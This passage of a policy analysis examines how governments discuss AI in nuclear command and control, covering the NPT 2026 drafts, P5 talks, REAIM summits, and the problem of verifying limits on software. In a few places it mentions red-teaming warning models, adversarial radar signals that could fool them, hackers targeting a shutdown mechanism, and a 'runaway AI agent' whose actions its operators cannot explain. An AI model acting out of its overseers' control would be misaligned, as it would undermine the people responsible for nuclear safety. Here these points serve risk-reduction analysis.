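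The promise is one of nine measures that the three governments thought the conference could endorse. In another, which comes closer to the problem of speed, the governments undertook to have procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis".

AI could allow a state to keep the first promise while undermining the second. An officer could still approve every step, but faster software could lead commanders to expect a faster answer from the leader. The two promises together would be a better basis for talks than human control alone, because officials can at least compare decision times in minutes. They would have to agree on what "sufficient" means, which the paper leaves open.

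China and Russia did not join. Russia could hardly have endorsed the whole paper, which condemned its "unprovoked and unlawful" war against Ukraine and its "reckless nuclear actions". China's absence is harder to explain, because two years later, in Lima, it accepted human control, though only over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The P5 process

The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have had their own forum, the P5 process, since 2010. Deputy ministers or technical experts from the five states meet irregularly to explain their nuclear doctrines to one another. Heads of state have never taken part. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that the most recent meeting took place in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, citing diplomats who asked not to be named. None of the five governments has publicly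 described the discussion.

France currently chairs the process. Its foreign minister announced in April that the five would be urged to discuss a moratorium on producing material for nuclear weapons, the treaty banning nuclear tests, and reducing strategic risks, and to hold new discussions on strategic stability. AI was not on the list, but an official could raise it under strategic risks or strategic stability, which are both broad enough to include a faulty warning system or software that tracks missile launchers.

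Discussion of AI would have to compete for time with a dispute about nuclear testing. The United States accuses China of setting off a small nuclear explosion in June 2020. In May 2026, France, Britain and the United States proposed that the five discuss better ways to detect tests. In the week of the October meeting, an American official repeated the accusation at a public event, in a presentation that several diplomatic observers called "confrontational". A government that has just faced such an accusation is unlikely to volunteer details of its warning software at the next session.

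The group does have some advantages. It includes Russia, which has no official channel with Washington on this subject, and its technical experts already meet occasionally. According to the Arms Control Association's factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, all five governments have separately affirmed human control in some form, but the major nuclear-armed states were not discussing how to put this into practice.

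In January 2022 the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had first agreed in 1985. The five could probably agree a similar statement about human control by using the narrowest version each of them already accepts. It would be worth having, mainly because Russia and China would be making the promise to the other three, but nobody would learn from it how a warning centre checks its software.

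Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association suggests a more technical subject, automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. For example, software that recommends a higher alert level might have no electronic connection to the system that changes the level, so a person would have to relay the recommendation. This resembles the separation between warning and launch that experts from the five countries had discussed at their roundtables. A firebreak addresses autonomy and, by adding a pause, speed. It does little about opacity, because the person relaying the recommendation may not understand it.

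### A dialogue among the three largest nuclear powers

Three of the five have now announced separate talks. Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Their joint statement repeated the 1985 sentence but set out no steps for managing nuclear risks. Its other reported points concern the United Nations, petroleum and the International Criminal Court.

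The text that Trump, Xi and Putin issued does not include AI among those points, although Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI during the same visit.

The dialogue could still become the most useful place to discuss AI. It would include the three states with the largest nuclear arsenals and avoid the NPT conference's disputes over the Middle East. China has traditionally refused arms control with the other two until they make deep cuts to their arsenals. But Xi did not repeat this condition in the remarks published before the meeting. It may be too early to call that a change of policy. Trump told Fox News the same morning that when he asks China to stop building weapons, the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000 of his own.

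Talks on avoiding false alarms would not require any side to give up weapons, so the condition might matter less for AI than for warheads. But Britain and France would be absent, and they are two of the three governments that promised human control over both a decision and the information behind it.

### How the 2026 Review Conference lost its text on AI

The largest forum on nuclear weapons is the NPT Review Conference, which meets about every five years and adopts final documents by consensus. In 2026 the treaty's 191 members met in New York for four weeks, until 22 May, under Do Hung Viet, a Vietnamese ambassador. Viet circulated a first draft of the final document on 6 May and revised it repeatedly.

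| Draft | Human control | Related risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 6 May | Effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times | Entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces, interference with command and communications |
| Second revision | Human control at all times, "full and effective" | Measures to reduce risks from AI |
| Third revision, 21 May | Removed | "Discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
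| Fourth revision, 22 May | Removed | Same general phrase |

Many delegations supported the sentence on human control. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reported that several thought the first draft did too little about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Several also wanted it to require human control over decisions on nuclear use, not only over the weapons, because a state could have people lock and guard its warheads but let a machine decide when to fire them.

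The first draft also covered two ways AI could cause a war without being connected to a launch system. One is entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, such as a satellite that warns of both kinds of missile. The other is interference with command and communications, which would include the cyberattacks that American and Chinese experts have studied. Neither risk appeared in the final version, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Although neither is a property of AI, agreeing on them would have given delegates two specific settings in which to ask which properties were dangerous.

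Other deletions affected how much time leaders have to decide. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, compared the second and third revisions and found that Viet had removed a call for the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and another for agreements to exchange notices and data. The third revision asked the nuclear-weapon states only to "explore voluntary measures". A lower alert level gives people more time to find an error, whether or not AI made it, so this change may have been as serious a loss as the deletion of the text on human control.

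*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the sentence on human control, calling it unnecessary. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone opposed the language on AI in nuclear command.

This is odd, because Russia had just affirmed something similar. In its national report to the conference, Russia gave human judgement a decisive role and, in a translation quoted by Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow*, called this approach "an absolute constant" as technology advances. This is firmer than General Karakaev's position in 2024. The newsletter's author knew of no earlier Russian statement of this kind.

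The most likely explanation is that Russia will describe its own practice but does not want other countries to set a standard for it. It had already told the UN that terms such as "meaningful human control" lacked a clear definition in international law. A sentence in a national report lets Russia decide what counts as decisive involvement, but 190 other governments could cite a conference document against Russia.

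Sethi and Samudra conclude more broadly that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a bargaining chip for later negotiations. The evidence for this is thin. They name only Russia as objecting, and the United States repeated its own pledge in its report to the same conference. The other four may have been content to let Russia object, but the deletion does not show that they wanted it.

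Consensus makes such deletions likely. If each of 191 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a paragraph, all of them would accept it only about 15% of the time, compared with 95% for a group of five. But Russia belongs to both groups, so moving the subject to the P5 process would not have removed its objection, though it might have made it easier to find out what Russia would accept.

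In the end Viet did not put the document to a decision, mainly because of a dispute over a sentence stating that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the sentence and Iran refused to accept it, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. This was the third review conference in a row to end without a final document.

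The failure to reach consensus made little difference on AI, because the fourth revision would have committed the 191 members only to general discussions of emerging technologies. The drafters had already dropped the stronger text to try to win consensus. The American delegate said afterwards that the United States had been prepared to accept the fourth revision, so it was willing to go without the sentence on human control, though this doesn't mean it opposed the sentence.

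Delegates also lost a procedure that could have helped. Under the third revision, each of the five nuclear-weapon states would have had a session at review conferences to discuss its national report, and the UN's disarmament office would have collected questions from other members beforehand. Switzerland, for example, could have asked the United States which actions are "critical" to informing a president's decision, or asked Russia what "decisive" involvement requires of an officer in a warning centre. InDepthNews reports that the fourth revision made these discussions private. The United States tried to save the section on reviewing the treaty by having it adopted as a separate decision, but Russia and China objected to taking it out of the package. The next review conference is in 2031.

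### Non-nuclear states that name attributes

Some countries without nuclear weapons have been more specific. The Stockholm Initiative is a group of 16 such states, which Sweden brought together in 2019 to promote nuclear disarmament. In a 2025 paper on AI and nuclear weapons, its members named bias and design flaws among the risks.

Bias here means a consistent tendency to err in one direction. A warning model trained mainly on one rival's military exercises might treat any large movement by that rival as preparation for an attack, and pay less attention to the same movement by another country. Running the model again would not reveal the bias, because it would repeat the error. Some language models instead change their advice from one run to the next, which a second run can expose.

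A design flaw is a mistake that engineers build into a system, such as making a warning system count one satellite's data as two sources.

These terms, bias and "design flaw", are closer to what Su and colleagues wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss than anything the P5 have published together. An engineer can test for bias by showing the model the same military movement attributed to different countries. "Design flaw" is less useful as an agreed item because it covers almost any mistake, and no government would defend the right to have one. Both terms describe failures, so neither would cover AI that threatens a state's second-strike capability by successfully finding its submarines.

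The Stockholm Initiative's members have no nuclear command systems, which makes it easier for them to write such a list but harder to act on it. They would need at least one nuclear-armed state to adopt their terms. France, Britain and the United States noted the group's disarmament proposals "with interest" in their 2022 paper, so those three might be the ones to approach first.

### The summits on military AI

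Governments have also met outside the nuclear forums, at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023. The United States, China, France and Britain signed its broad closing statement, in which governments called for more sharing of lessons on reducing risk. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

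At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, governments produced a Blueprint for Action. Its sentence on nuclear weapons repeats the 2022 paper almost word for word and calls it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in the actions that inform and execute decisions on nuclear use. France, Britain, the United States and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint. China had signed the statement in The Hague but did not endorse the Blueprint. Two months later, in Lima, it accepted a narrower nuclear pledge.

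Pakistan's endorsement is the most interesting of the four because Pakistan is outside the NPT and took no part in drafting the 2022 wording. It still accepted a promise that covers the information behind a launch order as well as the order itself. Pakistan would have a few minutes' warning at most, so it would find that promise harder to keep than the other three states would. India did not endorse the Blueprint, so the two rivals have no common text. India's later statement on human control covers only the launch decision.

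At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration. Britain and France did, but the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, did not. The American government evidently had not abandoned the nuclear principle, since it restated it in its NPT report three months later. But without American and Chinese endorsement of its latest text, REAIM is now a weaker forum for developing that principle.

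### The General Assembly and the treaty banning nuclear weapons

All nine nuclear-armed states belong to the UN General Assembly, and none has a veto there. A majority can therefore adopt wording that Russia or the United States would insist on removing from an NPT document, but the Assembly's resolutions on disarmament are not binding.

The General Assembly has approached the subject in two ways, one of which is a series of resolutions on military AI as a whole. After the first resolution, adopted in 2024, governments including Russia and Pakistan submitted their views. Under the next, Resolution 80/58 of December 2025, governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes this as the first such meeting under UN auspices. The meeting was informal, so delegates could raise a property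 such as opacity without having to negotiate wording on it.

The other approach deals with nuclear command directly. In autumn 2025, Mexico sponsored a resolution in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, pressing nuclear-armed states to maintain human control over NC3. The resolution is wider than the Lima pledge because NC3 includes the sensors and assessments that come before a decision, where speed and opacity matter most. But China and the United States disagree over what "NC3" covers, which could weaken the resolution.

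Sethi and Samudra see the NPT conference as a retreat from Mexico's resolution because the conference dropped wording that was softer than the resolution's. This comparison may not show much, because Mexico needed a majority in the First Committee but needed Russia's agreement at the NPT conference.

The most recent appeal came on 4 December 2026, when the members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended a week-long review conference in New York by calling on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. Lederer (2026), in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, reported that the 75 countries committed to the treaty also warned of the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command and control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so none of them explained there what human control would involve.

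### Whether human control makes nuclear use more legitimate

The appeal by the ban treaty's members bears on an argument that had led to the removal of a sentence on human control from another text three years earlier. At the summit in The Hague in 2023, the United States presented 12 proposals of its own for military AI. One asked states to keep human control over nuclear decisions, in the wording of the 2022 paper. Others covered the design of the systems, which should, for example, be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. That November, the United States opened a revised version for other countries to endorse, called the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It no longer included the nuclear sentence. Britain and France endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia did not.

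Governments without nuclear weapons had resisted the sentence. Su and colleagues learned that officials feared that insisting on human control might legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons. If governments jointly declare that a responsible nuclear decision is one that a person makes, they seem to accept that a nuclear decision can be responsible. A state that later used a nuclear weapon could argue that it had met the agreed standard because its president had decided freely after reading all the evidence.

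This fear has some basis in the language nuclear-armed states use. The 2022 paper calls decisions on nuclear use "sovereign", which suggests that they are each state's own business. At the 2026 NPT conference, an American delegate suggested that not every use of a nuclear weapon would have catastrophic humanitarian consequences. Sethi and Samudra show that successive drafts at the conference changed its stated concern from "any use" of nuclear weapons to "the use" and then to "nuclear war". A single battlefield strike might not count as nuclear war. Mexico complained that this trivialised the use of nuclear weapons.

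Even so, banning one way of doing something does not mean approving all the others. The laws of war require armies to treat prisoners humanely, and few people think this makes it lawful to start a war. A person might also refuse to launch, or ask for more evidence, as Stanislav Petrov did in effect when he judged an alarm to be false. A country that wants nuclear weapons never to be used has good reason to want someone able to do that.

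Drafters can also guard against the reading that a call for human control endorses a human decision to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul Blueprint states that its sentence on human control is without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. At the NPT conference, according to Sethi and Samudra, Cambodia insisted that states must not hand the choice to use a nuclear weapon to a machine. Cambodia's approach would probably be the better model for a future text, because it forbids a machine from making the decision without endorsing a human's decision to use the weapon.

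The record since 2023 suggests that many governments accept an answer like this. Mexico, which complained about trivialising nuclear use, also sponsored the resolution on human control. Indonesia and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, supported similar wording at the NPT conference. The members of the ban treaty, who reject nuclear weapons altogether, have now asked for human control too.

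A different form of the objection is harder to answer by redrafting. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of non-nuclear states that campaigns for disarmament, opposed the NPT conference's emphasis on "strategic risk reduction" because it thought nuclear-armed states would use that emphasis to attach conditions to disarmament. It thinks they should not be able to put off disarmament until the world is stable enough. On this view, states could spend years making nuclear command safer from AI while nobody reduces the number of warheads. France, Britain and the United States wrote in 2022 that reducing risks does not replace their disarmament obligations, but that statement won't settle a complaint about what they do.

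Talks on attributes would avoid the first form of the objection almost entirely. Governments can agree that a biased warning model is dangerous without implying that anyone may launch a nuclear weapon when the model is unbiased. The talks would still be open to the coalition's complaint, which applies to any measure that makes existing arsenals safer without making them smaller.

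## What a state reveals by naming its fears, and how promises could be checked

A government that tells a rival which properties of AI it finds destabilising also reveals something about its own forces. If Chinese officials asked for limits on software that tracks mobile launchers, American planners might conclude that China doubts its launchers can stay hidden. Promises have the same drawback, because a government that says it keeps neural networks out of early warning also tells its rivals that it uses older software there, or none.

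### What a rival learns from a complaint

Suppose state B thinks there is a 30% chance that state A's submarines have a weakness A knows about. B expects A to raise submarine tracking in talks 80% of the time if the weakness exists, and 20% of the time if it doesn't. When A does raise it, B can revise its estimate:

P(weakness | complaint) = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

If state A says it fears AI that could help find its submarines, its rival B has a better reason to spend money on sonar. A can foresee this and say nothing, so the most serious fears may be the least likely to reach the agenda. Governments will more readily admit to fears that reveal no weakness, such as the fear of a machine that launches missiles by itself. This may partly explain why they have named autonomy and hardly anything else.

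B also can't assume that A fears every technology it complains about. A might object to one simply because B is better at it.

The more specific a promise is, the more it reveals to an attacker. If a state promises that its leader will always have at least five minutes to decide, an attacker learns how much decision time it would need to eliminate. If the state promises that a second radar will confirm every alarm, the attacker learns that it would need to deceive two sensors.

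Governments can limit what they reveal by working through a fixed list. If both sides must discuss the same ten attributes, B learns nothing from seeing submarine tracking on the agenda and its estimate stays at 30%, though A's comments on the topic could still change it. Su and colleagues suggest a study under the UN's disarmament bodies that would ask states which risks they consider most urgent. In such a study, each government's worries would appear among many others. Some fears are already public. Researchers at Tsinghua University wrote about the tracking of mobile launchers in 2018, so Beijing would reveal little by raising it.

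### Enough inspection, but not too much

A state usually has to reveal more to let a rival check a promise than it did to make the promise. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons, though the usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. A state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors in, but Coe and Vaynman think states often refuse because inspectors would also see things that help an enemy.

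In their model, one state could arm in secret while another monitors it. The first state has no reason to cheat if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that the monitors catch an attempt to arm in a given round, and λ is the chance that it succeeds in that round. G is the gain from succeeding rather than being caught and punished, and k is the loss from trying. S is what the two states save by having a deal, and it is also the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for keeping it. δ discounts whatever comes a round later. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

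Monitors need to catch a larger share of secret attempts to arm when a state can arm faster. With invented values of 6 for S, 10 for G, 0.2 for k and 0.95 for δ, they need to catch only 12% of attempts if a secret effort has a 20% chance of succeeding in each round, 39% if the chance is 40%, and 91% if it is 60%.

The second requirement limits how thorough inspections can be. If inspectors learn where a state is vulnerable, their own government may do better by attacking or building up its forces than by keeping the deal. Suppose this happens once inspections are thorough enough to catch more than 60% of attempts. A deal is then possible in the first two cases but not in the third, where no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

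Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that concealed weapons work and protected him. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took his refusals as a sign he was hiding weapons, and the two sides never reached a deal that could have prevented the 2003 war.

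Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because they would have shown how little war material it had. The great powers did manage to limit large warships, which took years to build in places where spies could see them.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can make inspection safer. The United States first proposed inspections at any place and time, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed a sensor outside a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

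Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but three are too few to establish how often inspection was the decisive obstacle. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hardliners at home block agreements because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous to accept.

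### Software that changes after an inspection

Under this theory, limits on software are hard to verify. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections have to be more intrusive when a weapon is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian goods. An AI model can be all three, and an engineer can replace one in minutes, whereas a battleship takes years to build. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that almost all technology has some civilian use, which states don't want to give up.

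After inspectors approve a warning model, engineers could replace it with another. To guard against this, the inspectors could record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the model's file and changes if anyone alters the file. They could check the fingerprint later without seeing the model's contents. But they would also have to know that the command centre was running that file, and that no other computer there was running a different one.

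The Carnegie Endowment compares AI testing with crash tests for cars, but notes that models, unlike cars, change after release as developers update them and users discover new capabilities. Even an unchanged model can do a different job. In the earlier example of a system that ranks responses to an attack, a single setting determined whether it waited for approval or acted after three minutes.

The table applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to four attributes.

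| Attribute | What a rival can see from outside | What an inspector would need to see | What else the inspector might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity of a warning model | Almost nothing | The model, its test results and the officers' screens | Which attacks the model would miss |
| Speed of decision support | How fast forces react in exercises | Timing records from the command centre | How much warning the leader needs |
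| Autonomy of an uncrewed craft | Sea trials and bases | Its control software and radio links | How to find or divert it |
| Ability to track hidden missiles | Satellites and some undersea sensors | The software that combines the data | Which missiles the state has found |

Opacity is the hardest of these to check, because an inspector would have to see nearly everything that a rival can't see from outside. Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitors may miss cheating but never report cheating that didn't happen. That is reasonable for missiles, but two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a model is too opaque.

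Research on checking civilian AI agreements offers some help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks on large-scale AI development and use, with methods meant to protect state secrets, and lists unsolved technical problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends interviews and whistleblower programmes, which can test many kinds of claims. Monitoring every running copy of a model is harder, because inspectors have to know where all the copies are. One proposal is to secure a data centre so that the model can't leave, and then monitor the centre.

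These methods suit a building full of AI chips better than a command post, where a small model might run on one server. Whistleblowers would also take a much greater risk in a nuclear command than in a company. The nearest equivalent to the missile sensor would be an AI system that both governments trusted to test a model and report only whether it passed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this would depend on further progress in AI. Each government would also need to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with this system.

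Better surveillance from outside could replace some inspections, but it also helps an attacker. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) criticises earlier research for concentrating on how AI and advanced satellites benefit transparency. According to Coe and Vaynman, satellites made the first Soviet-American agreement on strategic arms possible because they could count missiles in fixed silos. A satellite network able to count mobile launchers could confirm a limit on them, but it could also help an attacker destroy them.

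### Why states wait, and why they suspect a trap

Governments could avoid some of these problems by agreeing on limits before anyone has built the systems. Justin Key Canfil of Carnegie Mellon University examines why they rarely do in *The Opacity Trap: Why States Wait to Govern Emerging Technologies* (2026). Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites the article when discussing how states want to keep their options open when they start adopting a technology.

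*Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper by Canfil (2019, revised 2026), describes how secrecy can cause delay. In this account, a leading state hides its work so that others can't copy it, but secrecy also makes it hard for states to judge one another's progress. By the time the leader learns that a rival is catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in use, and the leader is stuck in a competition it can't win. "Opacity" here means secrecy between governments, not a model that is hard to explain.

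Suppose the leading state believes it is five years ahead and rejects a limit, when its rival is only one year behind. Two years later both have the system, along with officers who depend on it and companies that sell it. Canfil concludes that early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted states with reason to think their lead will be short. His two main cases are weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems. Treaties in the 1970s banned hostile modification of the environment and nuclear weapons on the seabed, so early limits are possible, though neither technology had become central to any country's defence.

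By this logic, the United States should want limits on military AI if it expects China to catch up soon. In spring 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of copying leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. But policymakers who believe the winner will take everything may instead try harder to protect their lead. In the same article, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies attributed the lack of American support for formal talks to that belief.

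Each side also suspects the other's motives. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". People who attended the Geneva talks in 2024 said the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic. On the American side, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) assert that Beijing favors arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that a channel with China on AI would probably lead to intellectual property theft.

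Closer inspection would reassure Americans who expect cheating but confirm the fears of Chinese officials who expect a trap. However, Sullivan's remark is an American's account of Chinese thinking, and he also believed that Xi saw a need for cooperation. Six months after Geneva, Xi accepted the pledge on human control, which involved no inspection.

Political change might break such a deadlock. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. States that relied on informal understandings may then agree to light monitoring, while states that expected deception may risk an agreement with intensive verification. China and the United States seem closer to the second group, and intensive verification is especially difficult for software.

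Perry World House thinks people often overstate the obstacles. It argues that the pace of AI matters less than how fast armed forces can absorb it, which is slow enough for agreements to remain useful. This is convincing for a warning system that a military has to buy and test, and train hundreds of officers to use, but less so for an analyst who starts using a chatbot to write summaries one afternoon, or for an update to an installed model. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, worry that AI companies can change global security faster than governments can design rules.

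Perry World House also points out that companies' standards and testing practices are partly public. Governments could refer to them in an agreement without describing a secret programme. That would help with the disclosure problem. But the Carnegie Endowment describes tests for extreme risks in both countries as new and mostly unstandardised, so negotiators would first have to choose or develop a standard.

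### Promises that need no access to code

The simplest measure is for each state to publish a declaration. Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states describe their plans for AI in nuclear forces and commit to using it safely, perhaps with the support of the UN Security Council. A state can choose how much to disclose, and its rivals can't directly check what it says. Still, a leak or a defector could expose a false declaration if it was specific enough. For example, a state could declare that it will never raise its alert level on the basis of AI output alone. This commitment is clear, but it doesn't specify what other check is required.

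Governments can also exchange testing practices. The Carnegie Endowment recommends that China and the United States discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave. They would do better to share methods than results, because a pattern of radar signals that fooled an American warning model might also fool a Chinese model trained on similar data, and either country could use it in an attack.

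Notification works best when the other side can see the event. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) reports that participants in an unofficial Chinese-American dialogue in July 2025 suggested giving notice of missile launches. A rival that detects a launch without notice knows at once that the other side has broken its promise. It could not check a promise to announce updates to warning software this way, and each notice would reveal when the system was newest and least proven. Sea trials of uncrewed craft would be a better subject for notification because the other side could observe them. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing are planning covers events that have already gone wrong, so it would not provide advance notice of such trials.

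In a fail-safe review, a state looks for weaknesses in its own nuclear command that could lead to mistaken or unauthorised use. Su and colleagues want any future review like the American one of 2022 to cover failures of AI models and threats to information security. For example, reviewers could feed a model the same satellite's data twice and see whether it reports it as two independent sources. The state could announce that it had done such tests but keep the results secret. Its rivals would benefit from fewer false alarms even if they never saw the findings.

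Su and colleagues also suggest a shutdown mechanism for AI in the nuclear domain, inspired by a commitment technology companies made in Seoul in 2024. It could stop a malfunctioning system, but hackers could also target it, since turning off a warning system at the right moment would help a first strike. The state would need another way to watch for missiles before it would risk shutting the system down.

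### What the Cold War agreements did

Rules on behaviour avoid much of the inspection problem because the other side can often see whether a state is following them. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed on several such rules while each was preparing for war with the other. The two states also made it easier to communicate and shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons under control.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline under a memorandum signed on 20 June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried typed messages, not telephone calls. The memorandum required each government to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require either to send any. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline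 to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel kept fighting. The hotline clearly helped the two leaders explain themselves, but nobody can establish that it prevented a wider war.

Unlike Johnson, who knew where his aircraft were going and why, a leader who reports a runaway AI agent may not know what it has done or will do next. The recipient might then have to respond to a message that is honest but wrong.

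Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of 25 May 1972, American and Soviet crews had to avoid collisions, keep surveillance ships at a safe distance and refrain from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two navies also met every year to discuss incidents. Naval officials credited the agreement with reducing dangerous encounters, though a Soviet submarine still collided with the American aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk in 1984.

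A captain can see a gun pointing at the ship, but can't see an algorithm working out where a submarine is. The closest AI equivalent to a rule against pointing guns would therefore be a rule about visible conduct, such as how near an uncrewed vessel may come to a warship. Su and colleagues suggest building on the voluntary 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. The rules would have to be written into an uncrewed vessel's software, and another navy could judge whether they worked only by watching how the vessel behaved.

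The agreement on dangerous military activities, signed on 12 June 1989, is the closest precedent for protecting nuclear command. It covered four peacetime dangers: entering the other country's territory by accident, using lasers harmfully, disrupting operations in areas both sides had designated for special caution, and interfering with command-and-control networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment. Its effect is hard to judge because the Soviet Union collapsed less than two years after it came into force in January 1990.

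The rule on command networks suited jamming by forces operating near each other. An intruder can now enter a network from another continent, stay for years without damaging anything and leave no clear sign of who sent it. A new agreement would therefore have to cover secret access as well as damage, but the victim might still be unable to prove who had broken the agreement.

Permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons, are a precedent for sharing safety knowledge. Su and colleagues place this cooperation in the 1980s, but the first steps came earlier. President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, and a Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech that December, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it. The Soviet Union did develop its own controls, but it is unclear how much the American example contributed. Suspicion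 could still hinder sharing. When the United States helped Pakistan secure its arsenal after 2001, Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

The purpose of a lock on a nuclear weapon is easy to state and test, and a country can explain the principle without giving its rival a better weapon. AI safety knowledge is harder to share this way. Methods that make an AI model more reliable at warning of attacks could also improve a model that tracks submarines, so a state that taught them to its rival might make its own submarines easier to find.
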